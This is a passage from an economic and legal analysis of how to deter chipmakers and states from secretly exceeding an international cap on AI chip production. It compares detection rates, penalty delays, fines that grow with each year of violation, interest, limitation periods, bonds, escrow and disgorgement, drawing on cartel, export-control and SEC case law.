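| 0.25 (4 years) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 (2 years) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 (1 year) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 2.7 (4.5 months) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Improving detection helps most when detection is poor. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.25 nearly halves the multiple for an impatient seller, while raising it from 1 to 2.7 reduces the multiple only slightly. Each year cut from the penalty delay reduces the required fine by the same proportion, about 26 percent at a discount rate of 30 percent. Once inspectors find violations within a year or so, faster penalty procedures are the better investment.

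Faster detection has a further advantage when production continues, because it ends the production. Davis (1988), in *Time and Punishment*, analysed an offender who chooses how often to offend, knowing that more frequent crimes bring detection closer. The offender's income, after expected fines, must then be discounted at a rate that rises with the crime rate. In the notation used here, with an immediate penalty, the value of continuing to cheat is

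(g − λF)/(r + λ),

and the detection rate λ appears in the denominator alongside the discount rate. Suppose g is $1 billion a year, λ is 0.25, r is 10 percent and the fine is only $2 billion, so that cheating is worth $1.43 billion. Increasing the fine by a fifth lowers this to $1.14 billion. Increasing λ by a fifth lowers it to $1 billion, because the factory pays the fine more often and also loses its income sooner.

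If producing four times as many chips makes discovery four times as likely each year, the larger operation is worth $1.82 billion, only 27 percent more than the smaller one. Davis concluded that raising the probability of detection is more likely to deter offenders than a comparable increase in the penalty, whatever their attitude to risk. In Becker's analysis, this was true only for offenders who like risk. The advantage of raising the probability of detection disappears at the break-even point, where λF equals g and both changes have the same effect, so it matters most when fines are too small to stop cheating completely.

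Discounting weakens a penalty served over several years in a way that it does not weaken a lump-sum fine. *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) compares the deterrent effect of longer prison terms with that of a higher chance of imprisonment when offenders discount the future. Discounting favours the higher chance, because the extra years come at the end of the term. At a discount rate of 10 percent, ten years in prison are equivalent to 6.3 years of present punishment and twenty years to 8.6, assuming that each year is equally unpleasant. Doubling the sentence therefore adds only 37 percent to the expected punishment, whereas doubling the chance of conviction doubles it. The same applies to trade sanctions that run for a fixed number of years, so a threat to extend them from ten years to twenty would add little deterrence.

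Larger fines are cheaper for enforcers than more inspections, but they give a cheater more reason to spend on concealment, which can lower λ and offset part of the larger fine's effect. The law also limits fines. Houba and colleagues note that the European Union caps cartel fines at 10 percent of a company's total yearly turnover, and that American authorities have reduced fines for companies that could not pay. Under the European cap, only a company with a yearly turnover of at least $160 billion could receive the $16 billion fine needed to deter an impatient seller.

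If the largest enforceable fine is $10 billion, λ is 0.25 and the penalty delay is two years, the fine can deter a seller who discounts at 10 percent from any batch that earns less than about $5.8 billion. For a seller who discounts at 30 percent, the limit is only $2.5 billion, well below the rent in the example. Finding violations within a year on average and imposing the fine six months later would raise these limits to $8.6 billion and $6.6 billion.

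## Penalties that grow with time, and penalties that come earlier

A large enough fixed fine can keep a factory from starting undeclared production, but it gives a factory that has already started little reason to stop, because the chips it has sold remain as evidence. With the detection rate λ still at 0.25 a year, a factory is equally likely to pay a fixed fine of $4 billion whether it stops or goes on earning $1 billion a year.

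### A charge for each year of violation

An agreement can restore the reason to stop by making the fine grow with the length of the violation. Let f be the charge for each year of undeclared production and g the yearly profit from it. A factory that cheats for one more short period dt earns g × dt now and adds f × dt to its eventual fine. If the penalty takes effect on discovery, that addition has an expected present value of f × dt × λ/(r + λ). Cheating for even one more day therefore stops paying when

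f ≥ g × (r + λ)/λ.

At a discount rate of 10 percent, the multiple is 1.4, so the factory must owe $1.4 billion for each year of violation. A two-year penalty delay raises the multiple to 1.7. The same multiples apply to the seller of a single batch, because each day's output from the factory is in effect a small batch with its own fine. The condition is also the same in the first year as in the tenth.

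To deter the factory from starting, a charge of this kind must be higher on average than a fixed fine. After four years, the average time to discovery, the factory would owe $5.6 billion instead of $4 billion. The difference arises because the yearly charge is low when inspectors come early ($1.4 billion after one year) and high only when they come late, when it is discounted more heavily. The discount rate therefore matters even without a penalty delay. At a rate of 30 percent, the charge after four years would be 2.2 times the fixed fine.

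Some existing penalties combine a yearly charge with a one-time charge. *Penalties and the deterrence of unlawful collusion* (Harrington, 2014) describes the European Commission's formula for cartel fines, which takes up to 30 percent of a company's yearly sales for each year in the cartel, plus a one-time charge of 15 to 25 percent of yearly sales. A one-time charge helps when the yearly one is too low. If the chip factory owed only $1 billion per year of violation, an extra $1.1 billion would deter it from starting. But a factory that started anyway would still profit from continuing, since each further year would bring in $1 billion and add only about $0.7 billion to the expected fine.

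American export-control fines have a similar effect because they grow with the number and value of shipments. Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Under the same rule, the maximum for the hypothetical batch of 100,000 chips, which sells for $5 billion, would be $10 billion, or 2.5 times the scarcity rent. If the fine comes two years after discovery, that is enough to deter a seller who discounts at 10 percent, but not one who discounts at 30 percent, for whom the fine would have to be 4.0 times the rent.

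Peters considers the present limit too low to deter. A bill introduced by Congressman Keith Self would double it to four times the transaction value (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 for the bill on 22 April (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026).

A limit on what enforcers can collect brings back the original problem. If they can collect at most $10 billion, a charge of $1.4 billion a year reaches that limit after about seven years, and further cheating then adds nothing to the penalty. About one factory in six would go undetected that long. The chance to keep cheating at no added penalty also makes it slightly profitable to start, by about $230 million in present value.

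### Interest on the unpaid charge

Enforcers can offset the cheater's discounting by adding interest to each year's charge from the date of production until the date of payment. If the interest rate is i, the condition becomes

f ≥ g × (λ + r − i)/λ × e^((r−i)L).

When i equals r, the exponential term and the fraction both become 1, leaving f ≥ g. The charge for a year of violation then only has to match that year's profit, however long discovery and the legal procedure take, because the debt grows as fast as the cheater discounts it.

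| Interest rate | r = 10%, penalty on discovery | r = 10%, two years later | r = 30%, penalty on discovery | r = 30%, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 4% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Cheater's own discount rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even a multiple of 1 can produce a very large penalty. With interest at 10 percent, a factory that produced for four years would owe $4.9 billion on discovery, rising to $6.0 billion two years later. At 30 percent, it would owe $7.7 billion, rising to $14 billion.

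The multiple falls to 1 only if eventual discovery is certain and enforcers can collect the whole debt. If a fifth of violations are never discovered, the multiple rises to 1.25. Collection becomes doubtful at high interest rates, since a factory hidden for ten years would owe $64 billion at 30 percent interest. Enforcers also have to guess the cheater's discount rate. They could use the average return that companies require from new projects, which Gormsen and Huber put at 15.7 percent, but this would be too low for a manager who expects to leave soon.

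A penalty that leaves out interest can lose much of its real value. Harrington cites an estimate by Blackstone and Bowman that the lack of interest halved the real value of American cartel penalties in the mid-1970s, when the average cartel lasted 8.6 years. Inflation was high in that decade, so the loss would probably be smaller today.

### Harrington's accumulating penalty

Harrington's own model gives much lower multiples for cartels, even without interest. It has two main parameters. In any year of collusion, there is a probability α that the authorities discover, prosecute and convict the cartel. The other parameter, β, is the share of the accumulated penalty that disappears each year because old evidence is harder to find and the debt earns no interest. If F(t) is the penalty that a member would pay on conviction in year t, then

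F(t+1) = (1 − β)F(t) + f,

where f is the charge for one more year. Starting from zero, the penalty climbs towards f/β, at which point each new charge only replaces what has disappeared. With a charge of $0.5 billion and a β of 5 percent, it approaches $10 billion.

Each member can keep to the agreed price or undercut the others. Undercutting brings a higher profit for one year, after which the cartel breaks up for good. Harrington assumes that the authorities could still catch the firms in the year of the break-up but not later. Undercutting therefore removes the risk of paying the accumulated penalty after that year, and it becomes more attractive as the penalty grows.

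Let Δπ be the extra yearly profit from collusion, D the further profit from undercutting for one year, and v the value today of a dollar received a year from now. The cartel is unstable if

f/Δπ > (β/α) × [1 − (1 − (1 − α)v)/((1 − α)v) × D/Δπ].

The expression in square brackets is less than 1, so a multiple of β/α is always enough. Intuitively, the expected yearly penalty near the maximum is α × f/β, and a member does better by leaving if that is more than Δπ. The penalty deters the cartel even if it would take years to grow that large, because members who foresee a break-up in a later year have a reason to undercut one another the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the cartel never forms.

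Harrington took values of α from 5 to 20 percent, a range that includes the estimates from convicted cartels. He knew of no study that measured β, so he considered how much of a cartel's life the authorities could plausibly document. With a β of 2.5 percent, a cartel that lasted 12 years would pay penalties for about 10.5 of those years. With a β of 12.5 percent, it would pay for only 6.4 years, and he doubted that authorities miss more of a cartel's life than this. These ranges put β/α between 0.125 and 2.5.

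With a fixed penalty, nothing carries over from one year to the next, so β is 1 and the sufficient multiple is 1/α, or 5 to 20. This is a multiple of one year's profit, not of everything the cartel earned. Likewise, the $4 billion fixed fine for continuing chip production is four times the yearly profit. Harrington concluded that total American penalties of twice the overcharge, half in damages to customers and half in government fines, could well be enough.

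### A chipmaker without partners

The low multiples depend on cartel members undercutting one another, and a single chipmaker or state has no partner to undercut it. Suppose a chipmaker earns $1 billion a year from undeclared production, α is 15 percent, β is 5 percent and f is $0.5 billion. Then f is 0.5 times annual earnings, which is above β/α (0.33), so a cartel would never form in Harrington's model.

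The lone chipmaker would cheat as long as the year's profit exceeded the year's expected penalty. Even if stopping removed all risk, as Harrington assumes, cheating would remain profitable until the accumulated penalty passed $6.7 billion, which would take 21 years. The charge would limit how long the chipmaker cheats but wouldn't deter it from starting, because it would expect to make about $3.2 billion, discounted at 10 percent.

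Harrington's assumption about stopping also fits chips poorly. *Cartel Penalties Under Endogenous Detection* makes a similar assumption, on the grounds that evidence of collusion is less likely to emerge after a cartel dissolves, and that buyers now paying competitive prices have less reason to be suspicious.

A chipmaker doesn't escape its accumulated penalty by stopping, so only the charge for the next year can influence whether it continues. That charge has to satisfy the stricter condition, (r + λ)/λ.

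Part of Harrington's argument may still apply, because a cheating factory would probably need false records from a memory maker and a packaging plant. Either could expose the scheme, and a growing penalty would give them more reason to do so if the agreement rewarded the first company to confess. But unlike a cartel member that undercuts the others, neither would gain sales by leaving the scheme. If one government controls all the companies, it may also prevent them from confessing.

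Rewards for confession can also encourage repeated violations. *Cartel dynamics and Leniency policy* (Alventosa, Ordóñez-de-Haro and Rodero Cosano, 2025) models two firms whose fines depend on every undiscovered year of collusion, including years before they stopped, which is closer to a chipmaker's position. If the reduction for confessing is generous enough, the firms collude for a while, report themselves, and start again with a clean record. A chipmaker could do the same alone. If confession halved the charge of $1.4 billion to $0.7 billion, a chipmaker whose factory earned $1 billion a year could confess every year and keep $0.3 billion each time. The reduced charge should therefore never be less than the profit plus interest.

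Alventosa and colleagues also find that firms with a known final date may compete honestly at first and form a cartel only towards the end, when there is less time left for anyone to discover it. A chip agreement with a fixed expiry date would similarly tempt parties to cheat near the end, unless liability continued after it expired.

### Lost records and limitation periods

Lost records weaken a late penalty in the same way a higher discount rate does. If the provable part of each year's charge shrinks by β a year, the required multiple without interest is roughly (r + λ + β)/λ. At a discount rate of 10 percent, Harrington's range for β raises this multiple from 1.4 to between 1.5 and 1.9.

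Inspectors could prevent much of this loss by copying machine logs and purchase records as the factory creates them. The agreement could also presume that a violation began just after the last clean inspection unless the factory proves otherwise. But a factory with poor records might then pay for years when it did not cheat.

A limitation period can remove liability for older violations. On 24 April 2024, Congress extended the US period for most sanctions violations from five years to ten, according to *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations* (2024) from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers economic sanctions. Fenwick's *OFAC Publishes Guidance on 10-Year Sanctions Violations Statute of Limitations* notes that the extension did not revive cases that had already expired. It also left the period for export-control violations, a closely related kind of offence, at five years,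 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

Congress has considered closing this gap. In February 2026, Peters asked for a ten-year period for export controls, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 to approve a bill that would create one. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a June proposal to add the same text to the annual defence bill. Congress had not enacted the defence bill by 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and unfinished bills expire on 3 January 2027.

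The U.S. Senate's *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026), a matching bill from August, would count the ten years from the date of the violation, not from its discovery. Enforcers could meet the deadline for civil penalties by issuing a charging letter, even if the case were unfinished.

One recent case came close to the present five-year limit. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* describes a settlement with Plexon, a Texas company that exported brain-recording equipment to a Chinese military research institution between February 2022 and August 2023. BIS announced the settlement in August 2026, about six months before the fifth anniversary of the earliest exports.

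If a factory cheats continuously, a limitation period eventually stops the total charge from growing. After 12 years of violation, a factory under a five-year limit can be charged only for the last five years, and each new year replaces an old one. The table shows the required multiple if λ is 0.25 and the penalty takes effect on discovery.

| Interest and discount rate | No limit | Ten-year limit | Five-year limit |
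|---|---|---|---|
| No interest, r = 10% | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.69 |
| No interest, r = 30% | 2.20 | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| Interest at the cheater's own discount rate | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.40 |

With a five-year limit, interest at the cheater's own rate lowers the multiple only to 1.4, the level required for a patient cheater with no interest and no limit. The table also assumes that enforcers can open a case on the day they discover the violation. If they first need two years to gather evidence, they have to discover the violation within three years, and the multiple with interest rises from 1.4 to 1.9.

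An agreement could avoid this problem by starting the limitation period at discovery. However, an innocent factory operator might then face accusations about events so old that it no longer has the records to defend itself. Longer liability therefore requires longer record-keeping. After the limitation period for sanctions violations doubled, the Treasury also extended its record-keeping requirement from five to ten years, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS, OFAC Issue New Rules on Voluntary Self-Disclosures, Penalty Determinations, Recordkeeping* (2024).

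### Bonds and escrow

Enforcers could also require a chipmaker to post a bond before starting production. They would return it if inspectors found no violation within a set period. If a bank in a neutral country held the money, the chipmaker could not avoid the penalty by going bankrupt or refusing to pay.

A bond does less to overcome discounting. The chipmaker hands over the money on the first day whether or not it plans to cheat, so that early cost cannot influence its choice. The deterrent is the risk of losing the refund, which is itself years away. Suppose a bond B earns interest at a rate i and the chipmaker is due to get it back after T years. A single batch with a profit of S stops paying when

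B × e^(−(r−i)T) × (1 − e^(−λT)) ≥ S.

If a five-year bond earns 4 percent interest and the discount rate is 10 percent, the $4 billion batch requires a bond of $7.6 billion. That is more than the $6.8 billion fine that would deter the same seller with a two-year penalty delay. If the bond earned 10 percent, $5.6 billion would be enough.

An honest chipmaker pays for the bond too. It gives up the difference between its own 10 percent rate and the 4 percent the bond earns, which comes to about $2 billion in present value over the five years. If inspectors wrongly accused it and froze the refund during a two-year investigation, it would lose roughly another $1 billion by the time they cleared it. A small company might be unable to raise the money, which would protect the established makers from competition.

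The Plexon settlement contains a cheaper arrangement for known offenders. BIS suspended the $1.7 million fine and a five-year export ban, and Mondaq reports that BIS will waive both if the company completes an external audit and commits no further violations for five years. A repeat offence would trigger a penalty that BIS has already set, which should shorten the penalty delay. An innocent company loses nothing, but no deposit guarantees payment, and the arrangement starts only after a first offence.

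Escrow delays the gain itself. Buyers pay an independent account holder, who passes the money on once inspectors have cleared the production period. This could work against a maker that sells openly but understates the computing capacity of its chips. For the batch in the example, the maker would spend $1 billion on production and receive the $5 billion only if nobody noticed the discrepancy in time. If V is the sale value and C the production cost, cheating breaks even when the holding period is

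T = ln(V/C) / (λ + r − i).

If λ is 0.25 and the interest and discount rates are unchanged, the account holder would have to keep the money for 5.2 years. With quarterly visits that each have a 50% chance of detecting the violation, λ is about 2.7 and seven months would be enough.

Longer holds cost honest makers more. For a maker with lawful sales of $50 billion a year, a seven-month hold costs about $1.7 billion a year, or 3.4 percent of sales. A 5.2-year hold costs about $13 billion a year, which few companies could bear, so full escrow is practical only when inspections are fast.

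Escrow doesn't capture payments for chips sold in secret, but it could secure a fine for those sales if the account holder kept back part of the maker's lawful income. Retaining 10 percent of sales revenue for two years would keep $10 billion available for a fine and cost an honest maker about $0.6 billion a year. Freezing the account for another two years during a mistaken investigation would cost the maker a further $1.1 billion.

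### Suspending production on suspicion

Inspectors could also halt a maker's right to produce as soon as they had reasonable grounds for suspicion, without waiting for proof. If the maker with $50 billion of lawful sales earns a scarcity rent of $40,000 on each of the million chips it sells a year, a halt costs it about $3.3 billion a month. Deterring the $4 billion batch at a discount rate of 10 percent requires a penalty of $5.6 billion on discovery, equal to a halt of about seven weeks. At a discount rate of 30 percent, the halt would need to last 11 weeks. Both figures assume that the maker cannot make up the lost output later.

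A seven-week halt would cost an honest factory of this size $5.6 billion, just as much as a cheating one, and most of the factories under suspicion could easily be honest. Suppose one factory in 20 is cheating, and an inspection raises suspicion at 80 percent of cheating factories and 5 percent of honest ones. In 2,000 inspections, inspectors would suspect 80 cheating factories and 95 honest ones. A government could also make false accusations to shut down a rival's factories.

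Holding particular shipments would do much less damage. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* lists 705 detentions, 232 seizures and 29 orders denying export privileges in one year. There were about three times as many detentions as seizures, which suggests that many detentions end in release, though the two counts may cover different goods. If inspectors held 10,000 chips worth $500 million for two months and then cleared them, the delay would cost an innocent maker about $8 million at a discount rate of 10 percent.

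The agreement could compensate makers that inspectors clear without weakening deterrence, because guilty makers would receive nothing. Requiring the accusing government to pay part of the compensation would also discourage false accusations. However, inspectors might hesitate to act on a well-founded suspicion if a mistaken halt could cost billions in compensation. They could reduce that risk by letting the wafer factory keep running and holding only the packaged chips, so that a maker they later cleared would lose some weeks of income but no production.

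## Taking back past profits

Once a maker has sold its undeclared chips, or an operator has worn them out, inspectors have nothing left to hold or seize and can recover only money. One remedy is disgorgement, an order to hand over the profit from the violation, which would be $4 billion for the batch of 100,000 chips. But the maker may not have kept all of the profit, a court may measure it wrongly, and a cheater who risks losing only the profit has little reason not to try.

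### Who holds the gain

The total gain from the violation is what the chips earn for their final user minus what they cost to make. Everyone who handles the chips can take a share of it. The table follows one chip through a supply chain, using invented prices. The production cost includes the packaging plant's normal fee, and the buyer's income is the present value of its operating profit over the chip's lifetime.

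| Party | Receives | Pays | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant | $2,000 for falsifying records | Nothing extra | $2,000 |
| Maker | $30,000 from the broker | $10,000 for production, $2,000 to the packaging plant | $18,000 |
| Broker | $42,000 from the buyer | $30,000 to the maker, $1,000 for smuggling | $11,000 |
| Buyer | $50,000 from using the chip | $42,000 to the broker | $8,000 |
| Total | | | $39,000 |

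The gains add up to the $50,000 the chip earns, minus $10,000 for production and $1,000 for smuggling. Prices paid within the chain cancel out because each party deducts what it paid the previous one.

Without those deductions, a court would count the same money twice. Suppose the maker sells directly to the buyer for $50,000 a chip. The maker gains $40,000, while the buyer pays $50,000 and earns $50,000, so it gains nothing. A court that took both the maker's rent and the buyer's operating profit would collect $9 billion from a violation that produced a gain of $4 billion. An agreement might still deny the deduction to buyers who knew the chips were illegal, but the extra money would then be a fine.

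Enforcers who pursue only the maker can also recover too little. If chips depreciate slowly, a buyer who fears seizure would pay about $22,000 for an undeclared chip instead of $50,000. If the chip then wears out before inspectors find it, the maker has gained $12,000 and the buyer $28,000. Even if the maker handed over its entire profit, the buyers would keep $2.8 billion of the combined $4 billion gain.

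Seizure can cause double counting too. After three years, an operator whose chips depreciate slowly has earned $2.3 billion, discounted to the start, from chips that cost $1 billion to produce. If inspectors then seize the chips, an order for $1.3 billion (plus interest) removes the rest of the gain. An order for the full $4 billion would charge the operator for income that the seized chips will never earn.

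### Measuring the rent

To calculate the maker's profit, a court needs the price of each chip, the cost of making it and the number of chips. It also has to decide what would have happened without the violation.

In a cartel case, customers would have bought the goods anyway at a lower price, so the illicit profit is the overcharge, the difference between the price they paid and the price without the cartel. Under a production cap, a law-abiding maker would not have made the extra chips, so a violator's illicit profit is the full price less the production cost. A court that applied the cartel method might compare the $50,000 price with the roughly $31,000 that an H100 cost without a cap. It would then put the illicit profit at $1.9 billion and leave the violator with $2.1 billion.

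Courts would avoid one difficulty that arises with cartels. Boyer and colleagues explain that estimates based on the gap between price and cost tend to exaggerate the overcharge in concentrated industries, because companies there charge more than cost even without colluding. A court would face the same problem if it had to separate scarcity rent from ordinary market power in Nvidia's margins. It doesn't have to do this for an undeclared chip, because the maker had no right to either part of the margin.

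The best price for calculating the profit is the one the maker received. The price of licensed chips would overstate the profit if buyers demanded a discount for the risk of seizure, and understate it if they could not get a licence and paid extra on the black market. The licensed price is more useful when the maker has sold chips to a company it controls at an artificially low price.

Only costs that the maker would have avoided by obeying the cap should reduce the profit. These include wafers, memory, packaging and testing, but not a share of the design work and factory that the maker needed for its lawful chips anyway. If accountants assigned $15,000 of such shared costs to each undeclared chip, the measured profit would fall to $2.5 billion and the maker would keep $1.5 billion. The cost of building a secret factory should be deducted, because its owner built it for the violation.

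Selling a large undeclared batch also lowers the market price, which reduces what a maker earns on its lawful chips. Suppose the cap allows 5 million chips a year, the maker's share is 1 million, and each 1 percent of extra supply lowers the price by 1 percent. The 100,000 undeclared chips would lower the price by about $1,000. The maker would earn $3.9 billion on them but lose $1 billion on its lawful chips, for a net gain of $2.9 billion. A newcomer with no lawful sales would gain the full $3.9 billion, so small producers may be more tempted to cheat.

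The number of chips is hard to establish if nobody knows when production began. Boyer and colleagues describe a Canadian petrol cartel that prosecutors charged with fixing prices from January 2004 to June 2006. An unusual fall in price differences between sellers suggested that the cartel had started in January 2001, and one of the accused confirmed this at trial. If a chip factory had made undeclared chips at a steady rate from January 2001 to June 2006, a court that counted only those made from January 2004 would miss 55 percent of them.

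### Why returning the profit does not deter

Suppose a court measures the $4 billion perfectly, but there is only a 60 percent chance that enforcers will ever recover it. This could mean an 80 percent chance of discovering and proving the violation, followed by a 75 percent chance of collecting the money. The expected recovery is

0.6 × $4 billion = $2.4 billion,

which leaves the cheater with an expected profit of $1.6 billion before discounting. Becker's condition would require a penalty of at least $6.7 billion.

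Delays and measurement errors increase the cheater's expected profit. If detection takes four years on average, the penalty comes two years later and the discount rate is 10 percent, the expected recovery is worth only $1.4 billion on the day of the sale, so the cheater keeps an expected $2.6 billion. Charging interest at the cheater's own discount rate would bring this back down to $1.6 billion. If the court charges that interest but finds only 80 percent of the profit, the cheater keeps an expected $2.1 billion.

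### Gain or harm

A penalty can instead depend on the harm that the violation causes. Polinsky and Shavell (1993, published in a journal in 1994) compared the two approaches in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*. If courts measure everything correctly and always catch the offender, either approach deters acts that do more harm than good, but the two differ when courts make mistakes.

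If an act brings the offender $1,000 but the court estimates the gain at $950 and takes only that, the offender keeps $50 and will go ahead whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on harm would still exceed the offender's gain even if the court underestimated a $200,000 harm by 99 percent.

Polinsky and Shavell illustrated this with a hypothetical population of one million people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. Social welfare was highest, at $16.7 million, when people went ahead only if their gain was at least as large as the harm. They then let the court misjudge both amounts by up to $1 and assumed that people could foresee the mistakes. Social welfare fell by 32 percent with gain-based penalties and by less than 1 percent with harm-based ones. When the court could misjudge the harm by up to $25, the losses were 35 percent with gain-based penalties and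 4 percent with harm-based ones.

The result depends on people knowing in advance which mistakes the court will make. If the mistakes are unpredictable and average out to zero, and every violator is liable, a gain-based penalty takes the right amount on average and is just enough to deter. Polinsky and Shavell object that in that case it also deters acts whose benefits exceed their harm. Governments that had agreed to ban all production above a cap would hardly mind that. But a chipmaker can often predict that a court will underestimate its gain, because it controls its own records and knows which sales it has hidden.

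The harm from undeclared chips could far exceed the profit. Suppose the batch raises the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected harm is $10 billion, two and a half times the maker's gain. But another analyst could reasonably estimate the increase at a hundredth of a point, or at a whole point. A fine equal to the expected harm would then be $1 billion, too little to deter the maker, or $100 billion, more than almost any company could pay. Polinsky and Shavell show that harm is a better basis for fines than gain when errors in measuring harm are small enough, but nobody can be sure they would be for the risks of advanced AI.

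They also suggest a compromise penalty equal to the gain plus an additional amount large enough to deter even if the court has underestimated the gain. They favour it because lower penalties cost less to impose. In American injury lawsuits other than those over cars, legal fees and related expenses came to nearly a dollar for every dollar that defendants paid. The compromise suits a chip cap for a different reason, which is that the gain can be estimated from records of sales and production costs, while the harm from an extra chip is largely a matter of judgement. The possibility of very large harm is still a good reason to make the additional amount large.

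A penalty equal to the harm will not deter a violator who gains more than that. A dispute between two American states, also over a quota, illustrates this. Nebraska took more water from the Republican River basin than its agreement with Kansas allowed. Water was worth more on Nebraska's farmland than on Kansas's, so Nebraska could pay for the damage and still profit, as the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) recognised. The Court awarded Kansas $3.7 million for its losses and a further $1.8 million of Nebraska's gains, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kansas v. Nebraska and Colorado*. Kansas wanted more, but the Court considered partial disgorgement enough to stabilise the agreement. However, the Court had authority over both states, and no court has similar power over the United States and China.

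### What American securities law allows

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, has sought disgorgement since the 1970s. Courts have repeatedly had to decide whether disgorgement punishes offenders or only returns them to their earlier position, and the answer has affected how much the SEC can collect.

*Kokesh v. SEC* (2017) concerned Charles Kokesh, an investment adviser whose violations began in 1995. A lower court ordered him to give up nearly $35 million in gains, a remedy called disgorgement, and pay about $18 million in interest, according to The Regulatory Review's *Constraining the SEC's Enforcement Options* (2017). Of those gains, $29.9 million dated from outside the five-year limitation period for penalties, according to Akin Gump's *Kokesh v. SEC*. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the limit applied to disgorgement, which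 put roughly six-sevenths of the gains out of reach. It reasoned that disgorgement punished a violation of public law, did not always compensate victims and sometimes exceeded the offender's profit.

In *Liu et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court defined what the SEC could recover under its general power to seek fair remedies for investors. Charles Liu and his wife, Xin Wang, had raised nearly $27 million for a cancer-treatment centre and spent almost $20 million of it on supposed marketing costs and salaries. A lower court ordered them to repay all the money they had raised except about $235,000 left in the project's accounts. The Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that disgorgement must not exceed the offender's net profit and that the money should generally go to the victims.

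Courts must therefore deduct legitimate expenses. Law & Crime quoted the Court's observation that the couple's spending on a lease and medical equipment might have had value apart from the fraud. Under an old exception that the Court kept, a business whose entire profit comes from wrongdoing cannot reduce that profit by claiming inflated salaries and similar expenses. For the chip batch, a court following *Liu* would presumably deduct the $1 billion production cost but might refuse to deduct the cost of shell companies and forged papers.

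Under *Liu*, each offender should also generally return only its own profit, with an exception for partners who act together. This prevents double counting but can make recovery harder. In the supply chain described above, if the maker moved its money abroad, the other three parties would hold only $21,000 of the $39,000 gain on each chip. If the court treated all four as partners, it could collect the full $39,000 once, from whichever of them could pay. In *Liu* itself, according to the American government, Liu and Wang transferred most of the misappropriated funds to China, defied an order to bring them back and fled the United States.

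Six months after *Liu*, Congress gave the SEC an explicit power to seek disgorgement, with a limitation period of five or ten years depending on the violation. Appeal courts disagreed about whether the SEC had to prove that investors had lost money. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that it did not. Ongkaruck Sripetch had run fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 small companies, and the SEC wanted more than $4.1 million of his gains.

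The Court relied partly on a 1946 case about a coal company. The company had permission to run a railway across a man's land to carry coal from a particular tract, but it also carried coal from other tracts. The landowner suffered almost no damage, yet he received $500 as the fair value of the benefit the company had taken.

This way of measuring a gain could help when a state uses hidden chips for its own research and sells nothing, because the state could owe the market value of the computing. If a $50,000 chip depreciates slowly, it earns about $10,000 after running costs in its first year, so a state with 100,000 chips would owe $1 billion for that year. It would still have any models it had trained on the chips.

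*Sripetch* did not decide whether the government may keep the money if it cannot find the victims. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) describes the point about investor losses as the decision's only clear holding. Justice Clarence Thomas argued separately that defendants should now have the right to a jury.

A chip agreement would immediately raise the question about victims. Rival makers that obeyed the cap could claim a loss because the extra chips lowered the price of theirs. The people the cap is meant to protect from dangerous AI would find it much harder to prove what they had lost. The governments could avoid years of litigation by specifying in the agreement who receives the money (the inspectorate, for instance) and which costs a violator may deduct. They could also state openly that the payment includes a penalty,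 since an agreement between states is not bound by the limits American judges have placed on the SEC.

### A punitive multiple and the proportionality objection

The arithmetic supports charging more than the profit. If there is a 60 percent chance of recovery and courts find only 80 percent of the gain, the penalty must be

1 / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 2.1

times the measured profit. Compensating for the delays assumed earlier, at a discount rate of 10 percent and with no interest, raises this to about 3.6. For the batch, the court would measure a profit of $3.2 billion and impose a total penalty of $11.4 billion.

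American cartel law can also take more than the profit, but in a more limited way. *Challenges and Pitfalls in Cartel Policy and Fining* (Boyer, Faye and Kotchoni, 2017) describes the basic fine as the largest of three amounts: the offender's gain, the loss it caused, and a guideline figure that starts from 20 percent of the affected sales. The guideline figure for the batch would be $1 billion, so the fine would equal the $4 billion gain unless the court found a greater loss. With a 60 percent chance of recovery, a $4 billion fine would not deter the producer.

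One objection to taking a multiple of the maker's profits is that this is rarely the only punishment. A maker may also lose its remaining chips or its right to produce, and its executives may go to prison. A seven-week production halt alone can cost a large maker $5.6 billion. If enforcers impose such a halt and still apply the full multiple, they punish the maker more than deterrence requires. They should therefore subtract the value of the other sanctions first, although that value is hard to estimate for prison sentences and for states that do not think in terms of money.

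The proportionality objection is more fundamental. Boyer and colleagues define proportionality to mean that a sanction should match the harm and be no more severe than deterrence requires. They warn that dividing the harm by the probability of detection will often violate this principle. A company that commits ten similar offences but is caught once would pay ten times the harm of that one offence. If two makers produced identical batches, the one in a country with weaker inspections would face the larger fine.

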